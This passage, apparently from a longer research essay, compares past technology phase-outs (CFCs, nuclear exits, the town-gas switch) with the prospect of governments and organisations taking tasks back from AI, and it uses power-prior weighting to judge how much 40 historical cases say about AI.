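Which cases belong in the class depends on the question, as one of his exclusions shows. He left out the 61 automated government systems that Redden and colleagues had collected because their purpose, usually more efficient administration, seemed very different from what drives AI development. That is reasonable if the question is whether protesters can slow the leading AI companies, but the systems that governments had already put into use are among the closest cases available for studying whether an office can take decisions back from software.

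### How comparisons go wrong

In *Have we been here before?*, Kerr and Winskel (2022) warn that analogies for phase-outs tend to be "partial and anecdotal" and can therefore mislead. To learn how Britain could replace fossil fuel heating in homes, they reviewed experience with five types of technology in twenty countries. Outcomes depended on cost and performance, infrastructure, public acceptance, the interests of existing companies and policy design.

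People often cite Britain's switch from town gas to natural gas in the 1960s and 1970s, for example, as evidence that the country could switch again, to hydrogen. *Energy technology phase-out* (Kerr and Winskel, 2021) found real similarities, since both changes involve converting millions of household appliances. But natural gas was plentiful, less toxic than town gas and richer in energy, and it gave people better heating. Hydrogen's advantage is almost entirely that burning it releases no carbon dioxide. The earlier switch was also centrally controlled, while a new one would need many separate companies and public bodies to cooperate. The public accepted the earlier change largely because it improved their lives, so their acceptance is weak evidence that they would accept a change that did not.

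Kerr and Winskel acknowledge an "inevitable selectivity" in their choice of cases, which were some of the most prominent in debates about heating. Choosing prominent cases was sensible for a report meant to improve those debates, but a fair sample has to avoid selecting cases by prominence.

Researchers cannot match cases on every relevant feature. Jewell and Cherp describe a study of energy policies in 30 countries that identified 28 features of a country's circumstances that might affect whether a policy would work elsewhere. The study had enough data to assess only 12 of them fully. Even if each of the 28 were a simple yes or no, there would be more than 268 million combinations, so no past case is likely to match on all of them. A researcher has to choose a few features and defend the choice. Jewell and Cherp say there is no fail-safe algorithm for this, beyond looking for cases that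 involve the same kind of social process.

A comparison can be useful without supporting a forecast. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics say AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, develops faster, consists largely of software that inspectors would struggle to detect, and comes mainly from private companies. Hatz replies that many of the works do not need the two technologies to be alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, some learn from failed proposals, and some use past plans for international control to show that ambitious ideas once received serious attention. These uses can be valid, but estimating a chance of success from history does require the technologies to be similar.

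Maas is generally more hopeful about restraint, but his Verfassungsblog essay also gives reasons for caution. States found it easier to abandon a technology when it took long to develop, its reward was uncertain, and it had no profitable uses along the way. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked the technology. Maas thought in 2022 that these features were absent or weaker for AI, and that AI also lacked many of those that had made coordinated weapons bans possible.

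Profitable uses make delegation to AI harder to reverse, because each organisation that adopts AI gains something immediately. Because AI has no single owner, no institution can end a whole society's reliance on it by cancelling a programme, but a school or company can stop using its own system without waiting for everyone else.

### Testing the differences on examples

The importance of each difference depends on what the historical cases involved.

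The Montreal Protocol ended the use of CFCs but not the function they served, and people kept their refrigerators. Kerr and Winskel note in their 2021 report that each phase-out they examined also involved phasing in something new. Ending the delegation of decisions to AI is close to this pattern. If a company stops using AI to choose whom to interview, recruiters make the choice instead.

AI may lack a good substitute. Some chemical companies supported limits on CFCs because they expected to profit from the replacements. Harrison sees no obvious substitute for the most advanced AI models, and therefore thinks their makers are much less likely to support a phase-out. For the company's customers, going back to recruiters may resemble the switch to hydrogen, with the same service at a higher price. It would resemble the switch to natural gas only where recruiters do the job noticeably better.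 If the company relies on AI for something its staff never did, such as answering applicants at any hour in 40 languages, giving up AI would end that service too.

**Lost human skills.** Few of the phase-outs discussed so far required people to relearn an old job. Shops that stopped giving out plastic bags, for example, could order paper ones. When people delegate work to AI, the substitute is human skill, which they can lose while the AI does the work. The record of withdrawn AI systems suggests that this matters, since officials who still had human assessments to use could switch back far more quickly than those who had to train new assessors.

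After a nuclear exit, the reactors decay or workers dismantle them, so it becomes harder to return to the technology. Time may therefore have the opposite effect after delegation to AI, because the earlier human practice decays and it becomes harder to return the work to people. If a tenth of the staff who can do a job leave each year and nobody trains replacements, about 35 per cent will remain after ten years. Researchers could check how much this matters by recording, for each of the 400 attempts, whether the older method was still available when the government acted.

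CFCs had several uses, and the Montreal Protocol could end most of them while exempting asthma inhalers. AI has many more uses, and the same model may help a doctor, a tax inspector and a pupil. Suppose a society wanted to take back 20 tasks from AI, with a 90 per cent chance of success in each. If the outcomes were independent, it would have about a 12 per cent chance of taking back all 20. If it needed only the five most important, its chance of taking back all five would be about 59 per cent.

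Real outcomes would not be independent, because the uses share suppliers. Some works Hatz reviewed propose controlling the advanced chips that AI needs, since only a few companies make them. A government could in principle affect all 20 uses this way, but it would also interrupt uses it wanted to keep. New York's approach of reserving particular tasks for teachers may therefore be easier to sustain.

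The CFC phase-out took 36 years from the scientists' warning in 1974 to the deadline for developing countries. The four completed nuclear exits took 3 to 21 years from the decision. AI products change much faster, so a law that names a particular kind of system could be out of date before its deadline.

Governments can also act too quickly. Kerr and Winskel report that Japan's sudden closure of its reactors after the Fukushima accident raised electricity prices and contributed to a spike in winter deaths. They favour long notice periods for home heating, partly so that owners do not have to scrap equipment that still works. A long notice period for ending delegation to AI would have to include training, or fewer people would be able to take over by the time it ended. One advantage of fast adoption is that an office that started using AI two years ago probably still employs people who remember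 how to do the work.

Lost skills and the lack of a better substitute make AI look harder to give up than the typical product in the sample, but some reversals are easier because individual organisations can act alone. These differences would be hard to turn into a precise adjustment to the 25 per cent.

### How much forty cases are worth

One way to express doubt about premise 2 is to count each past case as a fraction of a case. Medical researchers use this method, known as the power prior, when combining an old trial with a new one. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) gives the version for successes and failures, which multiplies both counts by a weight between 0 and 1.

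The following numbers are invented. As before, 10 of 40 attempts succeeded. The researcher starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before seeing any data. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. With a weight of *w*, the estimated success rate for AI is:

estimate = (1 + 10*w*) / (2 + 40*w*)

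With 10 successes and 30 failures, the estimate is 11 divided by 42, or about 26 per cent, if each case counts fully. If each case counts for a tenth, the totals fall to 1 success and 3 failures, and the estimate is 2 divided by 6, or about 33 per cent.

| Weight of each past case | The 40 cases count as | Estimate for AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 26% | 14–40% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 27% | 11–47% |
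| 0.1 | 4 | 33% | 5–72% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 2.5–97.5% |

The estimate rises in the third row because the uniform prior is centred on 50 per cent and has more influence when the data are given less weight. The rise is therefore not evidence that AI is easier to reverse than other products. A more pessimistic researcher might start with the equivalent of one imaginary success and nine imaginary failures. The estimate would then be 22 per cent with the data at full weight and 14 per cent at a tenth of that weight, so giving past cases less weight would lower it.

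The wider range is the more important result. The historical record is as informative about past products as before, but the researcher now treats it as weaker evidence about AI. The chance that more than half of attempts to take tasks back from AI would succeed is less than 1 in 1,000 if the record gets full weight, and about 19 per cent if it gets a tenth of that. Someone using the lower weight could not rule out that most attempts would succeed, or that nearly all would fail.

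Lowering the weight also assumes that the difference between AI and past products could make AI either easier or harder to give up. A researcher who believes that lost skills will make AI harder to give up has to build that into the prior or lower the estimate directly, and explain by how much.

### Choosing the weight

*hdbayes (2025)*, which describes software for this kind of analysis, notes that multiplying the weight by the number of past cases gives the number of observations that the past is "worth". With a weight of one tenth, 40 past cases count as four observations. The choice of one tenth is arbitrary, but we can work out what it assumes.

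Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that gives the best predictions on average, using a standard score that penalises confident mistakes heavily. For a single success rate, his formula is:

best weight = 1 / (1 + 2*ND*)

*N* is the number of past cases. *D* measures the mismatch between the past success rate, *p*, and the rate for the new cases, *q*. It equals *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)), which is zero when the two rates are the same. The table applies the formula to a past rate of 25 per cent. The results are approximate because there are so few cases.

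| True success rate for AI | Best weight for 40 cases | What 40 cases are worth | What unlimited cases are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 40 | No limit |
| 20% | 0.63 | 25 | 68 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 5 | 5 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 3 | 4 |

The last column shows how little a bigger archive would help. If the true rate for AI were 10 per cent, even an unlimited number of historical cases would be worth no more than about five cases of the right kind. Extra cases make the researcher more certain of the historical rate, which differs from the rate for AI.

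By this formula, a weight of a tenth is right if the true rate for AI is about 9 per cent or about 48 per cent. A gap of that size is plausible, because technologies already differ by more than that. Only 2 of the 22 tobacco bans (9 per cent) may have succeeded, compared with 4 of the 10 nuclear exits, although neither group was a random sample.

The researcher cannot calculate the best weight from the formula alone, because it requires the success rate for AI, which is what the researcher wants to find out. A rough guess is good enough. Reznik shows that using twice the best weight makes the predictions only slightly worse.

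Researchers also can't rely on the data to determine how similar the two groups are. Pawel and colleagues tried this with two trials of the same drug, in which 70.9 and 71.5 per cent of patients had the recorded outcome. Although the results almost matched, the analysis added little to what had been assumed about the right weight at the start. They suggest that this is because there were only two sets of results to compare, however many patients each contained. For AI there is not yet a second set, so researchers have to choose the weight by judgement, and they should publish their reasons along with results for several other weights.

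Cases involving AI would narrow the range much faster. Suppose researchers kept the 40 historical cases at a tenth of their weight and added ten real attempts to take a task back from AI, two of which succeeded. The estimate would be 25 per cent, with a range of 8 to 48 per cent instead of 5 to 72. Together, the ten AI cases would carry two and a half times the weight of the 40 historical ones. To collect them fairly, researchers would need to list orders to withdraw AI systems as organisations issue them, before anyone knows which withdrawals will last.
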